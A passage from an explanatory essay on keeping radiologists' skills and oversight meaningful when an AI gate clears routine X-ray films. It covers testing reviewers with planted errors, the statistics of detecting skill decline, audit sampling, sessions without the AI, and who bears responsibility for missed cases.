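Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers, with and without the AI, on new cases for which independent experts have established the correct answers. Counting how many cases reviewers practice on doesn't show whether the practice works. If real errors are too rare for the test, the organization can plant some. It must count false alarms as well as misses, and repeat the test over time to see whether skill is declining. The test should include the kinds of cases people would face if the AI failed. For a radiologist who sees only the films the AI doesn't clear, these include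 the films it normally clears.

The organization should also test the AI alone on the same cases. In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers who contribute independent evidence should catch 91% of errors with the AI's help. If they catch only 80% at the same 5% false-alarm rate, their d′ is 2.5, no better than the AI's alone, so their own skill is adding nothing. They may be deferring to the AI or detecting only what it already detects.

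Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. If reviewers catch 50% of errors in the test, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. The table shows how far the true rate would have to fall before a second test of the same size could reliably tell the decline from chance. The first two standard errors come from Gan and Gan, and the other figures are calculated from them and the reading times in the invented X-ray department.

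| Test | Standard error of d′ | Detection would have to fall from 50% to about | Reading time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty and 100 sound cases | 0.25 | 25% | 8.3 hours |
| 100 faulty and 400 sound cases | 0.16 | 33% | 13.3 hours |
| 16 people, each with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases of their own | 0.06 | 43% | 8.3 hours |

Even if a radiologist spent a full working day on each test, she could therefore lose nearly half of her ability to catch errors before the results clearly showed the decline. Testing a whole department is more informative but can't identify which radiologist needs more practice.

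A good score also doesn't guarantee good oversight in ordinary work. People know when they are taking an exam, and planted errors test only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Radiologists catch more disease when it is common, so a test where half of the films are abnormal would probably overstate how much they catch in ordinary work. d′ also doesn't measure speed, so a reviewer could score well and still find errors too late to protect anyone.

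### Sending cleared cases back to people

An organization can return a random sample of cleared cases to people, which gives them some practice and helps monitor the AI. In the invented department, re-reading a tenth of the cleared films would take about 29 of the 288 minutes that the gate saves.

But the gate wrongly clears only 2 abnormal films per 1,000, so the sample contains an average of 0.2. Even if the radiologist checking the sample never missed a mistake, the department would have to take in 50,000 films to expect to find ten, which would take almost a year at 1,000 films a week. If she found exactly ten, the gate's true error rate could still plausibly be one that would produce an average of anywhere from 5 to 18 mistakes in a sample that size.

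Re-reading more cleared films each week would produce an answer sooner, but the total work would be the same. To expect to find ten mistakes, the department has to re-read about 1,410 films, which takes 24 hours whether it spreads them over ten weeks or a year. It could find more mistakes per hour by choosing films that only just passed the threshold, but it would then learn little about the films the AI was most sure of, including any from a new scanner that the AI confidently misreads.

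The sample is more promising as practice. It gives radiologists about 28 mostly normal films per 1,000, with modest extra work and without waiting for a rare mistake. The radiology trials did not measure readers' later skill, so it is unknown whether this is enough to preserve their sense of what is normal. The second reviews in laboratories that used AutoPap do not test this remedy either, because they covered the most suspicious slides rather than a random sample of released ones.

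### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which found that making people think for themselves before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. It is less clear that this builds skill, since the small study of trainee radiologists who read each film first found no clear gain in learning.

Judging first also gives up some of the time AI advice might save, since the person has to do the whole task. This hardly matters under a gate, because she has to examine the doubtful cases anyway. An organization could go further and never show her the AI's estimate. Withholding it made almost no difference to accuracy in the fact-checking experiment. Neither approach helps with the cases the gate clears, because no person judges those.

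### Working without the AI

Another option is to switch the gate off for a randomly chosen tenth of incoming films. This takes the same 29 extra minutes per 1,000 films as re-reading a tenth of the cleared ones. The radiologist gets the original mix of films, 30% of them abnormal, instead of a separate pile in which almost all are normal, so she may well read them more carefully. If the AI still scores these films in the background, the department can also audit it by comparing its answers with hers later.

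The evidence on sessions without AI is indirect. Pilots who have flown by hand recently do better in simulators, but researchers did not assign them different amounts of practice. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular work without it was not enough to prevent a decline. But the study had no group of doctors who always used AI, so it can't show whether the sessions without it helped. A proper test would randomly assign some radiologists to regular sessions without AI and compare everyone's unaided skill a year or two later.

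Even if such sessions don't improve anyone's skill, they let a department check whether it has enough staff to work without the AI. If the gate failed for a day, the invented department would need 18% more reading time.

### Choosing cases for juniors

Seniors could also choose instructive cases for juniors instead of relying on the ones the AI leaves. Research on medical simulation supports this for specific skills, but the studies of trainees and AI have not followed anyone who learned from chosen cases while AI took the cases it was sure of. A hospital that tries this should therefore test its juniors on unselected films as well as on films like those in the teaching collection.

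The new nuclear rules require a simulator used for training to match the plant closely enough for operators to learn the necessary skills, and the plant must keep testing the simulator throughout its life. Teaching collections may need similar checks because they can also go out of date. A junior who learns from ten-year-old films may be poorly prepared for a new scanner, and the AI may not work well with it either.

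### When an overseer can only take the blame

Suppose the law requires a radiologist to sign every report, including the 282 that the AI writes for the films it clears. At five seconds each, she finishes in about 24 minutes. She has almost no chance of noticing the two abnormal films among them, but she has signed both reports. Critics of human oversight argue that such an arrangement protects the hospital and the AI company more than the patient.

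Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that the burden of overseeing AI agents currently falls almost entirely on users, who rarely have the means to do it well. People who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention, and rule-makers rarely consider whether anyone could realistically comply at every decision. The AI Act might not prevent these problems. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. An overseer could therefore be blamed for breaking instructions that nobody could follow at the speed her employer expected.

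The objection is strong against making one person answer for every case, but weaker against making someone responsible for the gate as a whole. A senior radiologist who can't check each cleared film can still look at the audit results, raise the threshold or switch the gate off after two missed tumours in a week. She needs time, information and the authority to overrule a manager who wants the savings to do this. The Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support could help her get them, if regulators enforce it.

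Responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented the error. A radiologist can fairly be held responsible for a film she had time to read, but the hospital that chose the threshold and the company that supplied the AI had far more control over the outcome for a film that the gate cleared without her. Gan and Gan's tests could help settle the cases in between. If reviewers working at their normal speed catch only a fifth of planted errors, their employer can't reasonably present their signatures as a safeguard.
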